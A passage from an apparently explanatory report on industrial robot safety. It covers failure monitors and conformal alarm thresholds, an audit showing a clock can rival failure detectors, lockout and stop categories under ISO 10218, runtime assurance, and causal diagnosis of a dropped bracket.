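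Newer monitors work in similar ways. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure how much the outputs of several versions of a policy differ, and report accuracy 8 percentage points above existing methods. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses signals inside the network, as SAFE does, and raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above the threshold.

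### Setting the alarm threshold from successful runs

Each of these scores needs a threshold, and plants rarely have many recorded failures from which to choose one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from successful runs alone. In its simplest form, an engineer

1. records N successful runs with the monitor switched on;
2. takes the highest score from each run and sorts these N scores from lowest to highest;
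3. chooses α, the share of successful runs that may set off a false alarm;
4. uses the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 19 runs and a 5% error rate, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If nothing distinguishes a new successful run from these 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. Its chance of having the highest score, and so of setting off a false alarm, is 1 in 20, or 5%.

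Nineteen is also the smallest number of runs that can support a 5% rate. With 18 runs, the formula selects the nineteenth score, which doesn't exist. A 1% rate requires at least 99 runs.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have recorded, and the rate from any one set can be higher. There is about a 14% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that all 19 scores fall within the lowest 90% of the scores that successful runs produce. The true false-alarm rate will therefore be above 10% in about one calibration out of seven. Recording more runs makes this less likely.

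The calculation also assumes that future successful runs resemble the calibration runs. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new runs together would make no statistical difference. A new lamp above the tray, a different supplier of brackets or worn finger pads would break the assumption, and the plant would have to calibrate again. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which describes another monitor for vision-language-action models, points out that engineers cannot calibrate on tasks the robot has not yet encountered.

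Researchers sometimes depart from the exact method. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for having only a small number of runs and describes its error rate as approximate. Römer and colleagues tried several kinds of threshold for FIPER and preferred one that changes during the run and has no guarantee. With it, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in about a third of successful runs. With a threshold covered by the guarantee, it raised an alarm in only 16% of successful runs but caught 72% of failures.

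Even when all its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Engineers have to test a monitor on failures to find out how many it catches.

### A monitor for surgical robots

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 320 failed and 80 successful runs. The policies controlled a da Vinci research robot in four tasks. Picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post were simulated, while pulling back tissue and inserting a tube called a shunt used a real robot and artificial tissue. There were 20 types of failure, including dropped objects, bad grips, disturbed tissue, blood on the lens and a frozen camera image.

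The monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view should change over a few frames, given the movements the policy commands. It scores how badly the actual view fits. The researchers set each threshold with the method described above, using 19 successful runs per task and a 5% error rate.

| | Camera on the wrist | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 95.6% | 46.2% |
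| False alarms in successful runs | 2.5% | 0% |
| Dropped needles detected | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Dropped rings detected | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The camera's position made a large difference, as it probably would in the bracket cell. Without the commanded movements, the wrist camera's detection rate fell to 83.4%.

On average, the wrist-camera alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens to 3.4 seconds for a needle in an unusual starting position. The delay was 0.32 seconds for dropped rings. An object falls half a metre in that time, so in the bracket cell the alarm might sound as the bracket hit the floor, but it could still stop the arm from carrying on without the part.

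The headline figure is probably optimistic for everyday use. The researchers caused 230 of the failures deliberately, and the wrist camera detected 98.7% of those but only 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. Across four repetitions of the training, detection averaged 93.4% and false alarms 4.7%. The 2.5% false alarm rate comes from two false alarms in 80 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 8.7%.

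### How a clock beat a failure detector

A monitor can score well in tests without detecting anything about the failure. In most tests, a run ends when the robot completes the task or time runs out, so failed runs last longer. An alarm that simply goes off after a set time will therefore catch most failures without going off in most successful runs.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how far this effect could explain published results. They built a "detector" that counts steps and has no sensors, then calibrated and scored it in the same way as the real monitors. The table gives their results for FIPER's five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that did not. Time-weighted accuracy, which Römer and colleagues introduced with FIPER, gives less credit for detecting a failure the later the alarm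 comes.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted, FIPER | Time-weighted, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.712 | **0.971** | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

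The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. Its largest lead was on the task with the T-shaped object, where every failed run lasted the full 38 steps. Both methods caught nearly all the failures there, but the clock raised false alarms on 6% of the successful runs and FIPER on 56%. The clock's lead therefore came from fewer false alarms, and it does not show that FIPER's alarms depended on elapsed time.

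The chair task shows how the clock works. In Sentinel's test data, successful runs ended after 12 to 24 steps and failed ones after 40 to 84. The clock's threshold, calibrated on ten other successful runs, was 22.2 steps. The clock checked every four steps, so it raised its alarm at step 24. It caught all ten failures and raised two false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Sentinel's consistency check scored between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the version, and GPT-4o scored 0.95. With only 20 runs, the difference between GPT-4o and the clock could easily be due to chance.

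To test the cause, Li and colleagues collected 816 new simulated runs with a policy called GR00T N1.7 and changed only the rule for ending them. When every run lasted the same time, the clock scored 0.500, no better than guessing. When the same runs stopped at success, it scored 0.965. The researchers acknowledge that this is almost inevitable once successful runs end early, but it confirms that the stopping rule alone can create a near-perfect score.

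Time-weighted accuracy was largely free of the effect. The clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on this measure, and it scored clearly lower for stacking blocks and folding the rope. However, an alarm at the best possible fixed time, chosen with knowledge of the test runs, could have scored 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on the T-shaped object, slightly above FIPER on both.

That best possible score depends only on how long the runs last, so anyone can calculate it before testing a monitor. For balanced accuracy it is

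½ × (1 + D),

where D is the largest value, over all times, of the share of successful runs that have ended minus the share of failed runs that have ended. Suppose that after 12 seconds 90% of the successful runs have ended, but only 10% of the failed ones, and that the gap is never larger. D is then 0.8, and an alarm at 12 seconds scores 0.90. Li and colleagues calculated this ceiling for 25 published sets of runs, some of which may overlap, and found that it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them.

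A fairer comparison includes only runs still in progress at a given moment, so that elapsed time can't distinguish failures from successes. After a quarter of the maximum time, FIPER scored 0.547 on sorting and 0.601 on stacking, both better than chance. On the task with the T-shaped object, it was no better than chance at any of the moments tested.

Li and colleagues also tested whether camera images improve a monitor that already uses the time, the arm's position and its movements. In 1,248 further runs on two simulated tasks, adding images raised the chance of ranking a failed run above a successful one by 0.35 percentage points. The researchers had decided beforehand that a gain of less than 2 points would be too small to matter in practice. The test used one simple image measure, and an earlier test with 416 runs was inconclusive because one task had too few successes left to compare.

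The audit does not prove that these monitors are useless. It did not rerun SAFE's trained detector, for example, and SAFE's developers had already reduced the effect of run length by cutting all the runs of a task to the length of the shortest. Römer and colleagues had warned that scores added up over a whole run catch failures mainly because failed runs are longer. But until a monitor has outperformed a clock, its balanced accuracy is weak evidence that it can recognise a failure. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison for the surgical monitor, although it detected failures soon after they began, which would be hard to do just by waiting.

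Anyone who wants to judge a monitor can use the audit's five checks:

1. Find out when the test runs ended, what the time limit was, and how many successes and failures reached it.
2. Calculate the best score that run length alone could give.
3. Put a clock through the same calibration and alarm rules as the monitor.
4. Compare successes and failures that are still running at the same moment, and state how many there are of each. Li and colleagues required at least five.
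5. Choose the monitor's settings on one set of runs and score it on another. When Li and colleagues did this for FIPER, its time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average, and by 0.15 on the pretzel task.

A plant can also detect failures by timing the robot. If the bracket arm normally finishes in 10 seconds, a 12-second timeout costs almost nothing and will catch a stalled arm. A more expensive monitor is worth its price only if it catches failures that the timeout misses, or catches a failure soon enough to make a difference.

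### What false alarms cost

The bracket arm completes a cycle every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. Suppose that it drops one bracket in 1,000 and that its monitor performs as well as the surgical one, detecting 95.6% of failures and raising false alarms on 2.5% of successful cycles. The monitor would catch about eight of the day's nine drops and raise about 216 false alarms, or 26 for every real one. If an operator needs two minutes to check each alarm, the false ones would take more than seven hours a day.

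An operator who gets many false alarms will probably start to clear alarms without looking, and then the real ones won't help either. Checking every alarm is worse in another way, because each check inside the fence exposes someone to the arm.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) examined when it is worth acting on an alarm. They saved the state of a simulated robot at various points in a run, then continued from the same point with different responses, 128,340 times in all. When the response was to stop and start again, even an ideal detector was worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. Above that, the harm from needless restarts outweighed the benefit of ending failed runs early.

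The limit is lower still when failures are rare. If catching a drop saves ten minutes of work and a false alarm wastes two, a monitor that catches every drop breaks even when

0.001 × 10 = 0.999 × f × 2,

where f is the false-alarm rate. This gives f = 0.5%, a fifth of the surgical monitor's rate. Conformal prediction would need at least 199 successful runs to support it. To promise no more than one false alarm a day on average, it would need 8,639, which is about a day's production.

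The right rate also depends on what follows an alarm. Many more mistakes are acceptable when an alarm only adds a note to the log than when it stops the line. Before letting a new monitor stop the bracket arm, the plant could run the monitor silently for a week and have a technician compare its alarms with the brackets on the floor. If the arm replays programmed points, the rule for grip force and weight plus a timeout may be enough.

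## Stopping the robot and taking control of it

When a monitor raises an alarm, the arm may stop within a second, but a stopped arm can still be waiting for a signal to move. A technician who wants to look at the fingers has more to do before going in:

1. **Stop.** The technician uses the normal stop, and the arm comes to rest still holding its bracket.
2. **Make safe.** From outside the gate, the technician has the arm put the bracket down and move to a low position from which it cannot fall far.
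3. **Isolate the energy.** The technician switches off the electricity, closes the air valve and padlocks both. After releasing any stored energy, the technician presses the start button to check that nothing moves.
4. **Enter.** Anyone else who goes in adds a padlock of their own, so nobody can restore the power while that person is inside.
5. **Move the robot by hand control, if the repair needs it.** Everyone leaves and takes off their locks. The technician restores the power, selects manual mode and goes back in with the teach pendant.
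6. **Restart.** With everyone out and the gate shut, the technician resets the cell from a place with a full view of it, and starts the arm with a separate action.

Pressing an emergency-stop button does not replace the third step. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the US lockout rule requires a device that isolates the energy, and OSHA's definition of such a device excludes push buttons and selector switches. A button only sends a signal to a control circuit, which can fail or receive another signal. The firm also says OSHA has recognised that modern control circuits may be at least as safe as energy-isolating devices.

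A machine can still hold energy after its switch is locked. OSHA lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders as places where this energy can remain.

### Three ways to stop

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Motor power afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the brakes clamp the joints | Off | The arm may leave its planned path and jolt its load |
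| 1 | The controller slows the arm to a halt, then the power goes off | Off | The slowing depends on a working controller |
| 2 | The controller slows the arm to a halt and holds it there | On | The arm can move again at any moment |

After a category 2 stop, a separate safety function therefore has to monitor the joints and cut the power if they move. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) lists this "monitored standstill" among the new terms in the 2025 edition of the safety standard ISO 10218.

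Part 1 of ISO (2025), which covers the robot itself, distinguishes three stopping functions. A person triggers an emergency stop, which must be category 0 or 1. An open gate or a scanner triggers a protective stop. The normal stop is for events such as the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the normal stop should bring the robot to rest without unintentionally releasing the load, and should discourage people from using the emergency stop for everyday purposes.

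Nelson Shea (2025), who chairs the group behind the standard, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that Part 1 required only a few safety functions in 2011 and now requires more than 20. The EU listed both parts as harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. National standards bodies must withdraw conflicting standards by March 2027, according to the European foreword in ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025). But many cells built to the 2011 edition will remain in use for years.

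### Manual mode and the enabling switch

In manual mode at reduced speed, the arm moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. If it takes 0.35 seconds to stop, it travels at most 9 centimetres before stopping, compared with up to 53 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, reports that a safety function must monitor this speed on all but the weakest robots. With this monitoring, an error in the task program cannot make the arm move at production speed while a technician is beside it.

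The arm moves only while the technician holds an enabling switch on the pendant in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. After a hard squeeze, the technician has to release the switch completely before the arm can move again. The switch only permits movement, and the technician uses a separate control to move the arm. A second technician inside the cell needs their own enabling switch, since the first may not see that the second is in danger.

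### Why the safety controller is separate

The safety controller should be separate from the task program, because people change the task program often and a crash in the software that finds brackets must not disable the stop. The safety controller does much less, so engineers can test it thoroughly and then leave it alone. The separation matters even more if a learned policy drives the arm, because nobody can test every movement it might command.

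A performance level, or PL, limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, which means not working when somebody needs it. ISO 13849-1 defines five levels, from a to e. IBF Solutions lists the default levels for four functions in ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot cells.

| Safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c | Fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
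| Protective stop | PL d | Fewer than 10⁻⁶ |
| Enabling function | PL d | Fewer than 10⁻⁶ |
| Reduced speed | PL d | Fewer than 10⁻⁶ |

The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four, probably because it is a backup that works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button. A designer can depart from the defaults after a more detailed risk assessment.

The 2011 edition also required a structure in which no single fault could disable the function, which usually means two channels. According to KEBA, the draft of the new edition instead allowed the option of a rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. At that limit, one robot running continuously would have a dangerous failure about every 258 years on average, and a company with 1,000 such robots could expect up to four a year. KEBA's experts wonder whether the change will lead to single-channel designs.

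A low failure rate does not protect against a wrong setting. If somebody enters a speed limit of 2,500 millimetres per second instead of 250, even a safety controller that rarely fails will enforce the wrong limit. Two channels that run the same software can also share the same mistake. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared faults is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence there is to use different designs.

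### How far away a person must be

A light curtain has to be far enough from the arm that the arm stops before a person reaches it. The minimum distance is

S = K × T + C,

where K is the person's speed, T is the total stopping time and C is an allowance for reach. T covers the sensor, the safety controller and the braking of the arm. A person approaching at 1.6 metres per second while the cell takes 0.35 seconds to stop covers

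1.6 × 0.35 = 0.56 metres.

The allowance is needed because a hand can pass between the beams before the curtain detects the rest of the body. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 sets this allowance, C, at 0.85 metres if the thinnest object the curtain reliably detects is between 40 and 70 millimetres thick. The curtain must then stand at least 1.41 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach. A curtain that detects thinner objects can stand closer, because its allowance is at most about 0.21 metres.

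Some cells have no fixed boundary and instead slow or stop the arm depending on how close a person is. The distance must then include the arm's movement. Suppose the arm approaches the person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.25 seconds. It travels 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 metres, which brings the total to about 0.79 metres, not counting the allowance for reach and measurement errors. ISO (2025) covers this calculation in a mandatory annex of Part 2.

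If worn brakes or a heavier gripper raise the stopping time to 0.45 seconds, the curtain has to move back 16 centimetres. A technician who changes the brakes or the gripper should therefore measure the stopping time again.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

A sudden stop can make the bracket arm drop its part. In the earlier example, the grip can carry 10 newtons and the bracket weighs 0.5 kilograms. If the arm is lowering the bracket at 1.5 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds, the deceleration is 15 metres per second squared. The grip would have to supply 0.5 × (9.8 + 15) = 12.4 newtons, which is more than it can carry, so the bracket slips out. A stop that takes 0.25 seconds needs only 7.9 newtons, but the extra 0.15 seconds adds 24 centimetres to the separation distance.

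Shutting off the air can also open the fingers. Builders can fit a spring that keeps them closed or a valve that traps the air, but then the gripper still stores energy after lockout, so the technician should have the arm put the bracket down before shutting off the air. Heavier machines are more dangerous. OSHA warns that a burst hydraulic line can let an arm drop on a worker.

Technicians may also need to move the arm when it has no power, for example to free a trapped colleague. Both parts of ISO 10218 cover movement without drive power. Releasing a joint's brake may let the arm fall, so technicians should know beforehand which joints need support.

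A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so a category 0 stop could drop it onto the person who pressed the button. The robot could instead kneel or sit before switching off, as in a category 1 stop, but that relies on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. During repairs, a frame can hold the robot up so that it doesn't fall when it loses power.

No published ISO standard fully covers these machines in factories. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial settings. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels, but it excludes those whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control.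 A second part will deal with integrating balancing robots into workplaces.

In June 2026, ISO listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft under consultation. It still has to become a draft international standard, which needs the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and then pass a final vote. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on 21 September that no publication date had been announced. Novanta, whose staff take part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. Until the standard is published, a plant that buys a walking robot has to work out for itself what a safe stop is.

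### Handing control to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance is an alternative to cutting the power. An unverified controller, such as a learned policy, drives the robot, and a decision module switches to a simple controller with proven behaviour before the robot reaches a state from which it cannot recover. GURU traces this design, called the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by Sha and notes its later use in aircraft and spacecraft.

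Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested it on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They made the main controller steer the wrong way and varied how far ahead the decision module looked. The table shows their total results on the real robot across three circular paths and three set-ups of the backup controller.

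| Look-ahead | Takeovers by the backup | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety proof, a look-ahead of 0.05 seconds was always enough. The real robot had dynamics that the equations left out, so the proof, though correct for the model, did not hold for the robot until the researchers added a margin found by experiment. Even the last row is limited evidence, since with no violations in 70 takeovers the true rate could still be about 4%. Looking further ahead also makes the backup take over sooner, which gives the main controller less freedom.

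Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when such a guarantee holds for any policy, even one that somebody replaces during a run. The policy must have no other route to the motors, the backup must have a valid safety case, and the set of actions that the decision module permits must contain no unsafe one. If the chance of an error in that set is at most αₜ at check t, and the chance that the safety case fails is at most η, then

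P(safety violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

At 20 checks a second, an eight-hour shift includes 576,000 checks, so even a one-in-a-million risk at each check adds up to an upper bound of about 58% on the risk for the whole shift, which is too high to be useful. Wan and colleagues suggest calculating the permitted actions by a fixed rule, so that the only statistical risk comes from estimating the robot's state.

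Retries weaken the guarantee if the module tests each proposed action separately. Suppose that every proposal is unsafe and each test wrongly passes 5% of them. If the errors are independent, a policy that keeps proposing actions has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting an unsafe one approved within ten attempts, and a 92% chance within 50. This can happen even if the policy isn't malicious. The remedy is to approve a whole set of actions at once, with a limit on the chance that the set contains an unsafe action.

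No decision module can make up for sensors that miss a person. Suppose that a technician standing behind the fixture changes the probability of any set of sensor readings by at most 0.1. If the module must permit a movement 90% of the time when the space is empty, Wan and colleagues' second theorem implies that it will permit it at least 80% of the time when the technician is there.

Runtime assurance needs no access to the policy's weights, unlike methods that steer a network from inside, but it also reveals nothing about them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority, not making that controller verifiable. Runtime assurance also doesn't ensure that the robot does its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly protects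 the vehicle, for instance from collisions. The cell still needs its ordinary safety controller unless the decision module itself meets the required performance level.

### Mode confusion and remote control

A slow-moving arm may be running a slow section of an automatic program and speed up at the next step, so its speed does not show that it is in manual mode. Mode names also vary between manufacturers, and one's "Teach" is another's "Manual" or "T1". According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the mode selector should lock in each position, and each position should be clearly identifiable and allow only one mode. The standard also accepts other means, such as access codes. A key has the advantage that the technician can take it into the cell. If the robot uses a code instead, the display at the gate should show the mode.

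Remote control adds a second person who may want to move the arm. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists local control, remote control and single "point-of-control" among the new sections of ISO 10218-2. Under single-point control, only one station can start a movement, so an engineer in another building cannot start the arm while a technician is using the pendant. The engineer's screen may also show an empty cell when someone is standing behind the fixture, because the camera doesn't cover the floor there.

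Delay makes remote control even harder. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and a command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the arm, the arm keeps moving for at least half a second after the first sign of trouble, even if the engineer reacts instantly. In that time it travels half a metre at 1 metre per second, or 12.5 centimetres at 250 millimetres per second.

If the connection fails, a stop command cannot reach the arm. The remote station should therefore send a regular signal, and the arm's own controller should stop the arm if that signal is missing for, say, 0.2 seconds. When the connection returns, the controller should discard any old commands and wait for a new start command, because a technician may have approached the arm to find out why it stopped.

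## Finding the cause of a failure

With the arm stopped and the cell safe to enter, a technician may be tempted to tighten a hose, raise the grip force and restart. If the drops stop, nobody knows which change helped. If they return a week later, the technician has to start again with less evidence than before. A slower procedure usually saves time in the end:

1. Preserve the log. Copy the recording, the settings and the software versions before restarting anything, because a rolling buffer may overwrite them. Keep the dropped bracket too.
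2. Locate the failure onset, the earliest moment from which the run no longer returned to a successful course.
3. List the candidate causes layer by layer, including the air supply and the parts themselves.
4. Choose the test that best separates the remaining candidates.
5. Change one thing and confirm that the fault disappears.

### Tracing the dropped bracket

Suppose that the arm has dropped four brackets since Monday. The log of the latest drop counts time from the moment the fingers closed.

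| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The controller commands 25 newtons per finger, and the force sensor reads 25 |
| 0.8 s | The arm lifts slowly and weighs the bracket at 0.5 kg |
| 1.2 s | The grip force falls below 18.5 newtons |
| 1.3 s | The fast part of the lift begins, with a grip of 17 newtons |
| 1.5 s | The grip switch opens |
| 1.8 s | The camera shows the bracket bouncing off the edge of the tray |

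This lift needs at least 18.5 newtons per finger, so the onset is at 1.2 seconds. An alarm on the grip switch would have come 0.3 seconds later. The difference matters because the grip weakened before the fast part of the lift, so the acceleration didn't cause the weakness. The onset is when this run went wrong, but the fault that caused it may be weeks old.

The technician can then rule out most of the candidates without leaving the desk.

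| Layer | Candidate cause | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A damaged cable makes the force sensor read low, and the real cause is something else, such as oil | Yes |
| Task program | Somebody has lowered the grip setting | No, the command was 25 newtons |
| Motion planning | The lift accelerates too hard | No, the acceleration was the usual 5 metres per second squared |
| Motor control | A worn joint jerks | No, the joints followed the plan smoothly |
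| Safety controller | A sudden stop shook the bracket loose | No, the log contains no stop |
| Air supply | A hose fitting opens when the rising arm bends the hose | Yes |
| Air supply | A neighbouring press draws air from the shared line | Yes |
| Bracket | The bracket is too heavy | No, it weighed 0.5 kg |

From experience, the technician puts the probability that the fitting is the cause at 50%, the press at 30% and the sensor cable at 20%. The technician can test this by putting one pressure gauge on the wall outlet and another at the gripper, then repeating the lift. If only the gripper's gauge falls, the fitting is leaking. If both fall, the press is drawing the air. If neither falls, the sensor reading is wrong.

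When each cause predicts a definite result, the information that a test should provide, in bits, is

−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each result. The two gauges provide 1.49 bits in perhaps ten minutes. Fitting a new hose would take 20 minutes and provide 1 bit, because it separates the fitting from the other two causes but not those two from each other. Pressurising the gripper, closing the valve and watching for a leak with the arm at rest would provide nothing, since all three causes predict a steady pressure.

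The technician fits the gauges under lockout/tagout, leaves the cell and films them while the arm repeats the lift. Only the reading on the gripper's gauge falls. The technician replaces only the fitting, and the grip force now stays at 25 newtons. It would be stronger proof if the fault returned when the old fitting was put back for a few lifts without a bracket, because that would be unlikely to happen by coincidence. Raising the grip force at the same time as replacing the fitting would have hidden any remaining leak.

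### When a correlation names the wrong part

Suppose instead that the press caused the drops, and that the clamp on the fixture uses the same air supply. The pressure is low in 10% of cycles. In those cycles, the clamp closes slowly 90% of the time and the arm drops 10% of the brackets. At normal pressure, the clamp closes slowly 10% of the time and the arm drops 0.1% of the brackets.

The clamp has no effect on the fingers, so replacing it would leave the overall drop rate at 1.1%. But if the log doesn't include the pressure, the clamp will seem to cause the drops, because the arm drops 5% of brackets in cycles with a slow clamp and 0.2% in the others.

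The low pressure is a confounder, a shared cause that makes two of its effects rise and fall together. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, describe three levels of causal reasoning that Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie set out: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing a slow clamp changes how likely a drop is. Making the clamp slow does not. In symbols, the probability after an intervention is

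P(drop | do(slow clamp)) = Σ P(drop | slow clamp, pressure) × P(pressure),

where the sum runs over low and normal pressure. It comes to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 1.1%, and a fast clamp gives the same result.

A technician who has logged the pressure can compare slow and fast clamping at the same pressure, and the difference in dropped brackets disappears. Without a pressure log, the technician can deliberately slow the clamp and see whether the arm drops more brackets. Large logs also contain correlations that arise by chance. If a program tests 200 signals unrelated to the failure and flags any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, it will flag about ten.

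### Searching for the smallest change that would have worked

Diehl (2025), in *Explainable and Interpretable Methods for Handling Robot Task Failures*, presents a way to automate part of this reasoning, which he developed with Karinne Ramirez-Amaro. It uses a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of the entries in these tables:

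P(X₁, …, X_N) = Π P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ).

For the bracket arm, an arrow would run from air pressure to grip force, and others from grip force, weight, acceleration and friction to "bracket held". Another arrow would run from air pressure to the clamp, but none would run from the clamp to "bracket held".

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro learned their networks from simulated attempts to stack cubes and to drop spheres into containers. Simulation helps because the software sets the possible causes, so no hidden confounder can influence them. Even so, the learning program could not determine the direction of some arrows, so the researchers had to set them by hand.

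To explain a failure, the software divides each variable into ranges and starts from the ranges that the failed attempt fell in. It tries every way of moving one variable to a neighbouring range, then every combination of two such moves, and so on. It stops at the first combination whose predicted chance of success exceeds a threshold.

| Failed attempt | Predicted success | Smallest change found | Success after the change | Explanation |
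|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube released 5 cm up and 1.5 cm off centre | 58% | Release it from 3.2–4.5 cm | 91% | Too high |
| Cube 1.5 cm off centre in two directions | 2% | Move it one range closer in both | 100% | Too far left and too far back |
| Sphere dropped on a 15 cm plate | 58% | Use a 17–22 cm plate | 93% | Plate too small |

The same search can run before an action to prevent a failure. It prevented 97% of failures when the robot stacked one cube and 95% when it stacked three. The three-cube task is harder to diagnose by eye because a badly placed first cube may not bring the tower down until the robot adds the third.

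Before choosing a repair, the technician should check which variable has moved away from its normal value, because the smallest change that prevents a failure may not fix its cause. With a grip of 17 newtons, the bracket arm can carry 6.8 newtons. Reducing the acceleration from 5 to 3 metres per second squared would lower the demand to 0.5 × (9.8 + 3) = 6.4 newtons, so the search could correctly identify the lift as too fast. A slower lift would stop the drops for a while, but the fitting would keep leaking.

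The answer also depends on how wide the ranges are and, when several changes are equally small, on the order of the search. Like the search that explains behaviour trees, this one cannot find a cause that the engineers left out. Marfil and colleagues place the method on the level of doing, not imagining. It predicts what usually works with given settings, which differs slightly from what would have happened to this particular bracket.

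### Dating the onset automatically

Finding the onset of a failure by hand takes time. For *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026), six people spent more than 120 hours marking onsets and failure types in robot recordings. Their marks differed by only 50 milliseconds on average, because they followed explicit rules. A failed grasp followed by a successful retry does not count. If the robot moves on without achieving a step, the onset is when it moves on. If it gets stuck, the onset is when a time limit runs out.

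ProTracer, a diagnostic tool, works on a finished recording. It looks for moments when the gripper starts or stops opening or closing, or the robot's hand starts or stops moving. It picks camera images from around those moments and describes the movements between them in short sentences. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, then uses the images and sentences to identify when the failure began and what type it was, and to explain it.

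| What Gemini 3.1 Pro received | Average error in the onset | Within half a second |
|---|---|---|
| One video frame a second | 1.32 s | 28% |
| The same frames and the raw movement data | 0.90 s | 48% |
| ProTracer's images and sentences | 0.59 s | 71% |
| ProTracer without movement data | 1.18 s | 31% |
| ProTracer without images | 1.88 s | 24% |

These recordings lasted 12 seconds on average. On 100 longer ones, averaging 54 seconds, ProTracer's error rose to 4.06 seconds. It named the right type of failure 73% of the time on the short recordings and 58% on the long ones. Without images, it named the right type on only 15% of the short recordings, so movement data helps to date a failure but does little to identify what went wrong.

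Dong and colleagues also tried using a runtime monitor's first alarm to estimate the onset of the failure. Three monitors trained only on successful runs were off by 2.6 to 5.3 seconds on average, and at most 1.7% of their alarms fell within half a second of the onset. A technician should therefore read the log from before the alarm as well as after it.

For the bracket arm, even 0.59 seconds is coarse, because the whole failure, from weak grip to bouncing bracket, took 0.6 seconds. ProTracer also uses the position of the hand and the opening of the gripper but not the grip force, so it would probably date this failure to the slip at 1.5 seconds and miss the loss of force at 1.2 seconds. It would be most useful for finding the right few seconds in a long recording, which would cost about nine cents and take about a minute. The technician can then check the force readings, which distinguish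 the causes of a bad grasp far better than images do.

### How well AI models name a cause and a remedy

*FactoryBench* (2026) tests whether language models can use sensor data to work out what repair a robot needs. Its questions draw on about 15,000 recordings of industrial and collaborative arms picking and placing parts, driving screws and inserting pegs. In many of the recordings, the researchers had deliberately caused a fault. The questions cover four skills: identifying the robot's current state, predicting the effect of an event, working out what would have happened under different circumstances, and naming a root cause and its remedy.

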